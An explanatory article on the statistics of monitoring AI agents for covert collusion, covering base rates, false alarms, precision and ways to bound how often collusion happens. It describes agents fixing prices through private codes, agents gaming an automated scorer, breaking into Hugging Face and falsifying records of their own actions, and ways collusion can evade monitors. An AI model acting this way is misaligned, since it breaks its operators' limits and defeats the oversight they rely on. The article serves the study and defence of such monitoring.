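# Base rates and false alarms when monitoring AI agents for covert collusion

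## What is covert collusion between AI agents, and what does a monitor for it decide?

Covert collusion between AI agents occurs when two or more agents coordinate toward a goal their operator did not approve and hide this from whoever oversees them. An agent here is a large language model running in a software loop that lets it plan, act through tools, look at the result and repeat. A monitor gives the agents' behaviour a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most of the behaviour it scores is probably honest, so false alarms can easily outnumber the cases of collusion it catches. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how rare collusion is, as well as on how well the monitor detects it.

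The nearest established term is "secret collusion". *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. The collusion is secret when agents coordinate through steganography, which hides messages inside communication that looks ordinary. Covert collusion is slightly wider, since agents can also conceal what they are doing without hidden messages.

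They argue that an agent can gain more by colluding secretly than by colluding openly or acting honestly. An agent's objective is J = g + h, where g is its main goal, say profit, and h covers the conditions on how it may pursue that goal. Suppose honest trading earns 10, collusion earns 14, and the operator docks 8 from any agent it catches. Honest agents get 10, open colluders get 14 − 8 = 6, and secret colluders get the full 14. Optimisation toward a badly specified objective can be enough to produce secret collusion, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

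Price-fixing is a good running example, and agents have already tried it in simulation. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied a simulated market where language-model agents run competing vending businesses and email each other. One agent told a rival that a few operators had been talking about coordinating, proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and asked whether the rival would align. Agents could also do this covertly. Two sellers could agree once, in an unmonitored exchange, that "slow morning here" means hold the price and "busy morning here" means raise it 25 cents tomorrow. Their emails would then contain only small talk, while their prices moved together.

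### Three forms, and the evidence each leaves

The vending email is a stated agreement, and the remarks about the morning are a private code. Sellers can also coordinate tacitly, with neutral messages or none, because each has the same reason to keep prices up and can see what the other charges.

When agents state an agreement to collude, one message may be enough to show it, provided the monitor reads the channel they used. But messages can also suggest collusion that the agents don't carry out. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents write with what they then do, and uses the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude in text but then often choose non-collusive actions.

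With a private code, no single remark is incriminating. What remains is a statistical link: "busy morning" comes before a price rise more often than chance allows, over many days. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes to look for exactly this kind of dependence between agents' outputs and later outcomes across repeated runs, and to check it by shuffling the agents' identities and seeing whether the pattern disappears. The carrier need not be a phrase, either. In Ghanem's example of firms rigging a procurement auction, the bidding agents signal through the wording of bids, their timing or the order of queries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a further variant in which every message is true and harmless and the sequence carries the signal, so that a detector built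 for steganography finds nothing. (Some codes leave no statistical trace in the text at all.)

Human firms have long coordinated tacitly. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, write that firms can cooperate by observing and matching each other's moves without direct communication. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, study the same possibility in language-model agents that set prices. The evidence for tacit coordination is in the agents' actions, such as keeping prices above the competitive level. But prices also stay high when suppliers charge more, so the monitor needs to compare the agents' actions with what honest agents would have done. Nakamura and colleagues use the result that the same protocol produces without collusion as the reference, and measure how far the group's joint result falls short of it.

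Researchers differ on whether tacit coordination counts as covert collusion. Li and colleagues never flag an agent that raises, cuts or matches prices on its own initiative. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) require communication for collusion, but they count an agent's past actions as communication if other agents observe them. Two sellers who silently match each other's prices could therefore be honest under the first rule and colluding under the second. Any estimate of how common collusion is depends on whether tacit coordination counts.

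### What a monitor can see

Motwani and colleagues distinguish a monitor that can only read the communication channels from one that can also inspect each agent's internal state. In practice, monitors can draw on three kinds of material, which are messages, actions and their timing, and internal activations. Actions include setting prices, voting and calling software tools. Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while it produces text, and a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers, can turn them into a score.

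How much of this a monitor can see depends largely on who runs it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by governance: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on open infrastructure with no central authority. In the first case, the operator can log the private channels and read the instructions it gave each agent. If it also runs the models on its own machines, it can record their activations. An outside party can see far less. As Ghanem stresses, no organisation can inspect the inside of another's models, so a monitor that covers several firms has to rely on messages, tool calls and timing, and often on only some of those.

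Suppose the two vending sellers belong to different firms. Each firm can examine its own agent closely but sees only the other agent's outward behaviour. The company hosting the market may see both agents' emails and prices, but not their internals. A firm may not have full access even to its own agent. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that probes cannot be used on systems built on closed models that the operator reaches only through a provider's interface.

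Inspecting each agent separately is not enough to rule out covert collusion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that coordination may look benign even to someone who reads every message.

### From a score to an alarm

A monitor has to turn whatever it observes into a yes or a no. Mohsin and Rahman describe how this works for a group that talks for four rounds, with each agent writing one message per round. The monitor scores every agent in every round, combines the scores so far into one risk value for the group, and raises an alarm the first time that value exceeds the threshold.

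In an invented example, two of four sellers use the code about the morning. A score of 3 means three standard deviations above a normal message, and the risk value is the highest score any agent has in the current round. Over four rounds, the risk values are 0.8, 1.4, 2.7 and 3.4. The monitor first raises an alarm in the fourth round if the threshold is 3.0, but never raises one if it is 3.5, even though the agents behave the same way in both cases.

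An alarm indicates only that some group of agents colluded during an episode, which is one complete multi-agent run. Rose and colleagues note that testing for this does not require knowing which group it was. The alternative is that nobody colluded. Mohsin and Rahman include in this category honest agents that coordinate through a private channel, agents that receive an instruction to collude and refuse it, and agents that openly argue for the option the colluders want. A threshold that avoids false alarms on idle chatter may still produce them in these cases.

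Now run the monitor on 100 episodes, and suppose that someone knows the truth about each.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Covert collusion | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Four quantities follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of all episodes that contain covert collusion: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of colluding episodes that raise an alarm: 8 of 10, or 80%.
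- The false-alarm rate is the share of honest episodes that raise one: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are true: 8 of 17, or about 47%.

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. In this table the false-alarm rate is 10%, but 53% of alarms are false. Statisticians have older names for some of these quantities. They call recall the "power" of a test or its true-positive rate, and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate or the probability of a type I error.

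### Moving the threshold

Each threshold gives one pair of recall and false-alarm rate, known as an operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more colluders and disturbs more honest agents. For the same 100 episodes:

| Threshold | Colluding episodes with an alarm | Honest episodes with an alarm | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.0 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
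| 3.0 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 100% | 70% | 14% |

The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") joins points that plot a monitor's recall on the vertical axis against its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. It runs from the bottom-left corner, where nothing raises an alarm, to the top-right corner, where everything does. Random guessing produces the diagonal between those corners, and a perfect monitor's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top.

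AUROC is the area under that curve, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen colluding episode scores above a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve through the points above has an area of 0.91.

A monitor with that AUROC may still be poor, because AUROC averages recall over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, including many that no operator would tolerate. Another monitor might score nine of the 90 honest episodes (perhaps the ones with legitimate private coordination) above every colluding episode and the other 81 below all of them. Its AUROC would be 81/90, or 0.90, almost the same as before. Yet its recall would be zero at any false-alarm rate below 10%, because any threshold low enough to flag a colluding episode would also flag those nine honest ones.

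### Failed attempts and the unit of counting

Two decisions change all of these numbers without touching the monitor.

Papers differ on whether a failed attempt counts as collusion. Li and colleagues count a price-fixing proposal whether or not anyone acts on it, citing antitrust law, where an agreement between competitors to coordinate is itself the violation. Rose and colleagues use a stricter criterion that requires every member of the group to communicate and take the harmful action. Mohsin and Rahman treat the choice between counting all attempts and counting only successful ones as part of defining "detecting collusion".

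Suppose that in four of the ten colluding episodes the sellers agreed on a price and then one of them undercut it, and that three of those four raised an alarm at the threshold of 3.0. If only successful collusion counts, the four episodes move to the honest row and the base rate drops from 10% to 6%. The monitor still raises the same 17 alarms, but recall becomes 5 of 6, or 83%, the false-alarm rate rises to 12 of 94, or about 13%, and precision falls from 47% to 5 of 17, or 29%.

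For oversight, it makes more sense to count attempts, defining covert collusion by the coordination, whether or not the agents gain from it. An operator would presumably want to know about two agents that tried to fix prices and failed. A proposal that the other agent rejects is a harder case, since only one agent was willing. Li and colleagues can still flag the email that made the offer, because they assess each email separately.

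The other decision is whether the monitor judges episodes, agents, pairs of agents or messages. Suppose each episode has four agents and four rounds, and each colluding episode contains one colluding pair whose members each send one coded message. The same 100 episodes then have a different base rate for each of the four units.

| Unit | Number in 100 episodes | Colluding | Base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
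| Message | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% |
| Pair of agents | 600 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Agent | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Episode | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per message or per episode. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, and the errors are independent, an honest episode with 16 messages has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm.

The episode is a sensible default, because collusion involves several agents acting over time and a single message can look fine on its own. But alarms on long episodes are harder to review. One run of the vending market lasts a simulated year, so an alarm that flags the whole run without locating the collusion leaves the reviewer with a lot of email to read.

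## Why does an accurate monitor produce mostly false alarms when collusion is rare?

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 episodes a day and 10 of them involve covert collusion, a base rate of 0.01%. The operator's monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. This false-alarm rate is realistic, since Mohsin and Rahman report the recall of collusion monitors mainly at that rate.

On an average day this monitor catches 9 of the 10 colluding episodes. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 honest ones, which is about 1,000. So a reviewer who opens an alarm has 9 chances in 1,009 of finding collusion, and precision is about 0.9%. The monitor still classifies 99% of all episodes correctly. (A monitor that never raised an alarm would do better on that measure, with 99.99%.)

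Honest episodes outnumber colluding ones by 9,999 to 1, so a monitor that flags 1% of honest episodes and 90% of colluding ones raises far more false alarms than true ones.

### Bayes' theorem and the odds form

Precision is the probability of collusion given an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives it in terms of quantities that a test of the monitor can supply, plus the base rate:

P(collusion | alarm) = P(alarm | collusion) × P(collusion) / P(alarm)

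The vertical bar means "given". P(alarm | collusion) is recall, r, and P(collusion) is the base rate, b. An alarm can come from a colluding episode, with probability b × r, or from an honest one, with probability (1 − b) × f, where f is the false-alarm rate. P(alarm) is the sum of the two, so:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the example that is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or 0.9%.

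Odds make the same result easier to work with. Dividing the probability of collusion given an alarm by the probability of honesty given an alarm cancels P(alarm) and leaves:

odds of collusion after an alarm = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The odds of collusion after an alarm are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before checking the monitor, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more often the monitor flags a colluding episode than an honest one. Here the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds after an alarm are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The alarm is strong evidence because it makes collusion about 89 times as probable as before, but that only raises the probability from 0.01% to about 0.89%.

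*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tools that label US defendants as at high risk of violent re-arrest before trial. At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 to be right half the time. At 3% it needs about 32, and Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6. For the collusion example, the required ratio is 9,999.

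Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores cannot close the gap if the episodes stay in the same order, because each threshold on the new scale flags exactly the same episodes as some threshold on the old one. An operator who converts suspicion scores into better probabilities therefore learns more about how likely an alarm is to be correct, but gets no better trade-offs between catching collusion and raising false alarms.

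### How low the false-alarm rate has to be

Solving the odds form for f gives the false-alarm rate that a wanted precision p requires:

f = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

For a precision of 50%, the last factor is 1, and f is 0.9 / 9,999, or about 9 in 100,000. The monitor then raises nine true alarms and nine false ones a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises 111 times as many false alarms. A precision of 90% would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

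Most alarms will be false whenever the false-alarm rate is higher than the odds of collusion, because recall can't exceed 100%. When collusion is rare, those odds are nearly equal to the base rate.

The table gives precision for a monitor with 90% recall.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 90% | 98.9% |
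| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Each time collusion becomes ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate must fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision is below one half in every row.

Higher recall helps much less. In the odds form, doubling recall has the same effect as halving the false-alarm rate, but a monitor that already catches 90% of collusion has almost no room to improve. Perfect recall would lift precision in the worked example from 0.9% to 1.0%. Halving the false-alarm rate would lift it to 1.8%, and a tenfold cut to 8.3%. Even if the stricter threshold behind that tenfold cut also halved recall to 45%, precision would be 4.3%, nearly five times the original figure. (The monitor would then miss more than half of the collusion, which precision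 doesn't register.)

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson studied this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which asked what a system that watches a network for break-ins would have to achieve to be useful. The base-rate fallacy is judging a result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

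He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that log 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each leaves traces in 10 records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

With 100,000 events a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer sees about one false alarm a day. Precision is then 66% if the detector catches every intrusion and 58% if it catches 70% of them. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, or fifty for each intrusion, and precision is about 2% at best. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 per event, and that the difficulty of suppressing false alarms limits such systems more than the difficulty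 of recognising intrusions. He advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than with the total number of events.

His requirement rests on two guesses. He had no measured rate of intrusions, so he called his probabilities subjective. He also assumed that an officer would tolerate at most 50% false alarms. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and other plants. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting the alarm well before false alarms reached 50%.

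Axelsson compared his target false-alarm rate with published tests and found that several detectors' rates were 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best signature-based detectors, which match activity against known attacks, came close to the target, but anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity, did not. A monitor for private codes is probably more like an anomaly detector, because two agents can invent a code that isn't on any list of known ones.

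Erbacher (2022) revisited the question in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found little progress outside signature-based detection. Most systems still had false-alarm rates around 1 in 100, and a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000. These rates were 100 to 1,000 times higher than Axelsson's target. Erbacher gives the example of a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of network packets at a site that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. It would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, the site would need about 36,900 analysts on every shift.

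The headcount is best read as an illustration, because packets are much smaller units than Axelsson's events and a practical system would presumably merge many alarms about the same connection. Erbacher's review is also not a complete survey, and the papers it covers use terms differently. Some use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, and a few use it for the share of attacks that a detector misses.

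Of the 49 security authors who gave feedback for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers. The problem also persists in practice. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran five recent intrusion detectors on a company computer with constantly changing activity and no attacks, and three had false-alarm rates above 23%.

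Monitors for AI agents show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors for agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in their data. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, with 77% recall at a false-alarm rate of 19%. Its precision is 7.6% if attackers hijack 2% of sessions, and 0.4% if they hijack 0.1%. A monitor that uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge each action did considerably better on another benchmark, with 88% recall and a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Its precision is 32% at the 2% attack rate, but with the same recall and false-alarm rate it would be about 0.2% at the worked example's base rate of 0.01%.

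### Is low precision harmless when checking is cheap?

One could argue that 0.9% is good enough, because a thousand wasted checks a day are worthwhile if each takes five minutes and a missed case could be catastrophic.

I think this reply is right about workload in the worked example. At Erbacher's rate of 12 checks an hour, a day's 1,009 alarms take 84 hours to check, or about eleven people working eight hours each. They would see nine of the day's ten colluding episodes. If they read 1,009 random episodes a day instead, they would find a colluding one about every ten days. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) recommends a similar use for a monitor that detects when an agent has silently failed at its task. With 63% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor has a precision of 25% if one run in twenty fails and 6% if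 one in a hundred does, so the paper proposes using it to rank runs for human review.

But even when each alarm is quick to check, the total workload can be large. If the same ten colluding episodes occurred among 10 million episodes a day instead of 100,000, the monitor would raise about 100,000 alarms a day. Reading them would take more than 1,000 people, who would still see only nine cases of collusion.

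The reply also depends on reviewers judging the alarms correctly, but they make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the honest ones. Of the 1,009 alarms, they would confirm about 8 true and 50 false, so only 14% of the confirmed cases would be real. Five minutes may be enough to judge an email that proposes a price, but it is hardly enough to establish that "busy morning here" comes before a price rise more often than chance allows.

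Axelsson also expected low precision to teach the officer to ignore alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) likewise lists alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting and overlook true alarms, among the harms of false positives. If that happens, the operator does the checks and still has a catastrophic miss. How quickly it happens to people who review AI agents has to be measured, because Axelsson's evidence about plant operators is only indirect.

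Finally, the reply works only if an alarm leads to a check. If an alarm automatically shut the agents down, then at 0.9% precision the operator would stop 111 honest episodes for each colluding one. Pollanen's equivalent measure for defendants is the "number needed to detain", which is 1 divided by precision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when intruders are rare and that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies instead.

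### What precision leaves open

An operator who cared only about precision would keep raising the threshold until the monitor almost never fired. Orthrus, one of the detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested, comes close to this. On a server that attackers had hijacked to mine cryptocurrency, it flagged 9 of about 31,700 malicious processes, files and network connections, and 9 of about 226,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 0.03%. The nine correct alarms might still lead an analyst to the attack, since all the malicious items were part of it. To choose between this setting and one that raises more alarms, the operator has to weigh the harm from misses against the reviewers' time.

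The formula uses one false-alarm rate for all honest episodes, though some are much easier to mistake for collusion than others. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues calculate a precision of 11.7% if all harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all resemble attacks. Precision can therefore differ threefold between two deployments with the same detector and base rate.

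Published precision figures also need care. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examined ThreaTrace, an intrusion detector with a reported precision of 93.8%. Only 7 of its 994 alarms, or 0.7%, were on items with an attack label. The scoring method also credited the detector with attack items up to two steps from an alarm, and dropped false alarms within two steps of an attack item.

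Even when calculated correctly, a monitor's precision on a test set applies only at that test set's base rate. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. On a test set in which half the episodes are collusive, the monitor from the worked example would have a precision of 98.9%. Predicting its precision in deployment requires an estimate of how common collusion is there.

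## How common is covert collusion, and can its base rate be measured?

There is no agreed figure for how common covert collusion is. Published counts range from no serious case in tens of millions of coding sessions to about 1,200 agents on one unauthorised message board. Both counts can be right because they cover different models doing different work.

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, each the record of one agent's session. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate internal testing. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

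If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most about 1 session in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. This is not a base rate for collusion, because the monitor checks for misalignment in general. An agent misbehaving on its own can raise the same alert, and two colluding agents may raise none if each session looks harmless by itself.

### The message-board incident

Two months later, agents that OpenAI was training began leaving each other notes on an internal server. On 12 May 2026, an agent made the first request, asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe how long the company took to understand the activity. An internal team saw message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the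 evaluation behind it could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the server to fail. By then the board held hundreds of thousands of posts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026).

OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the board, and agents started a new board on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in a day later, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting.

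Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the July events at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 4% used the board and about 2.3% took part in the attack.

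Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They worked together on a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

This was clearly coordination toward a goal that OpenAI had not approved. Whether the agents hid it is less clear. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they wrote openly on a server that OpenAI's staff could read, and some staff did notice. On the other hand, at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small. Whenever agents gave a reason for tampering in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a human.

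A scorer is one of the ways an operator checks its agents, so it seems fair to treat deceiving it as hiding from oversight. By that standard, the agents who worked on falsifying transcripts colluded covertly, while those who only traded hints on the board colluded openly. Counting only agents with falsified transcripts would give less than a tenth of the rate obtained by counting everyone who posted.

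The base rate also depends on the unit of counting. OpenAI had set up each agent's run as a separate piece of work, but the message board connected about 1,200 of them. Perhaps 4% of the agents colluded, but if the connected runs are counted as a single episode, that whole episode was collusive.

### Posts on a public wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers found more agents communicating where they shouldn't. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to answer timed questions by searching the web, and they used the wiki to share answers. The researchers believe these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

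The agents first posted there on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports about 13,000 edits over the next week, roughly 70% of the total. Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July.

These posts fit the description of covert collusion even less closely. Von Arx and colleagues use "collude" for cooperation that gains the agents an unintended advantage on their task, whether or not they conceal it. Anyone could read the posts. The researchers also had no access to the agents' reasoning, which might have shown whether the agents were trying to avoid notice.

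The posts don't give a rate either. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 distinct names that the agents gave themselves, but one agent can use several names, and the number of agents that worked on these tasks without posting isn't public.

More cases turned up as soon as people looked. Five days after the wiki report, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described further traces, including close to 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task on cancer statistics. Known cases therefore undercount the real number by an unknown amount. They depend on a website keeping its logs and on someone searching them, and companies may be slow to publish what they find. (An earlier article by Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's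 AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks.)

OpenAI has since started to publish such cases more systematically. In September 2026, it released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Reports like these show what agents can do, but estimating how often they do it also requires the number of comparable runs in which they didn't.

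### Collusion comes in clusters

The July incident was concentrated in a small part of OpenAI's work. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

One internal research model accounted for most of the activity, mainly in runs that used a very large amount of reasoning. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

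An agent's chance of colluding depended most on whether it had found the others through the shared board. Perhaps one in forty of the agents launched joined the attack on Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. A few agents read the board and refused to join.

An average over all of an operator's episodes hides these differences. Suppose that in the worked example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, all 10 of the day's collusive episodes occur among 1,000 in which agents work on very hard tasks and can write to a shared space.

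| Setting | Episodes | Colluding | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard tasks, shared channel | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 990 | 0% |
| All episodes | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 999.9 | 0.9% |

The average base rate of 0.01% matches neither setting. About half the alarms in the first setting are true, while all the alarms in the second are false and make the nine true ones hard to find. An operator that knows which setting an alarm came from can better decide how seriously to take it.

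The useful base rates are conditional ones, which give the share of episodes that are collusive for a particular model, kind of task and means of communication. These rates change over time. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication became more frequent during one training run. They may also depend on the monitor, if agents that expect to be caught collude less or hide it better.

### What a count of zero can show

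An operator that has found no collusion can still put an upper limit on the base rate of collusion. Suppose the operator checks n independent episodes with a perfect monitor. If the base rate is b, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − b)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when b is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the base rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

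A real monitor misses some collusion. With recall r, an episode leads to a detected case with probability b × r, so the limit becomes:

b < 3 / (n × r)

The table applies this to 20 million episodes with no detected case, which is roughly the position OpenAI described in March.

| Recall | Upper limit on the base rate |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1 in 6 million |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 |
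| 0.1% | 1 in 6,700 |

Even with a recall of 1%, a count of zero would rule out the rate of 1 in 10,000 used in the worked example. But this upper limit on the rate of collusion is only as reliable as the estimate of recall, which is hard to establish for collusion. The monitor had flagged every interaction that OpenAI's employees separately reported. If there had been 30 such reports, the rule of three would put recall above 90%, but only for the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice. If two agents use a private code that the monitor can't detect at all, recall for that kind of collusion is zero, and the count puts no limit on how common it is.

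Testing a monitor on past incidents has a similar weakness. OpenAI found that its monitors were very effective at flagging the July activity in retrospect, and would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it had also used the investigation's findings to improve recall on those behaviours. Recall may be much lower for a kind of collusion nobody has seen yet.

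The limit also applies only to the episodes that the operator monitored. OpenAI's five months of monitoring ended before the first note appeared in May, and its monitors weren't running on the July evaluations. The rate could be below 1 in 6 million among staff coding sessions and still be several percent among agents that can't solve their task and have found a place to exchange messages.

The episodes also have to be independent. Suppose the 20 million episodes come in batches of 1,000 that share a model, a set of tasks and a channel, and collusion either spreads through a batch or never starts there. The operator then has 20,000 independent observations. With perfect recall, it can conclude only that collusion starts in fewer than 1 batch in 6,700.

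### Subtracting the expected false alarms

When a monitor does raise alarms, an operator can estimate the base rate without checking any of them. The method comes from medical screening, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen correction after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. The share of episodes that raise an alarm, a, is the denominator of the earlier formula for precision:

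a = b × r + (1 − b) × f

Here f is the false-alarm rate. Solving for the base rate gives:

b = (a − f) / (r − f)

In the first example, the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and it raised 17 alarms in 100 episodes. The estimated base rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%, which matches the true rate.

In the 100,000 episodes with a base rate of 0.01%, about 1.0089% raise an alarm, and false alarms account for 0.9999 percentage points of that. The same calculation now depends on the tiny difference between 1.0089% and the assumed false-alarm rate of 1%. If the true false-alarm rate is 1.01% and the operator believes it is 1%, the estimate is 0.021%, about twice the real base rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.99%, the estimate is negative.

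Few operators could measure a false-alarm rate that precisely. Suppose an operator runs the monitor on 10,000 episodes known to be honest, and 100 raise an alarm. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate then runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. That margin of 0.2 percentage points is twenty times the base rate. Even narrowing the margin to 0.01 points, the same size as the base rate, would take about 3.8 million honest episodes.

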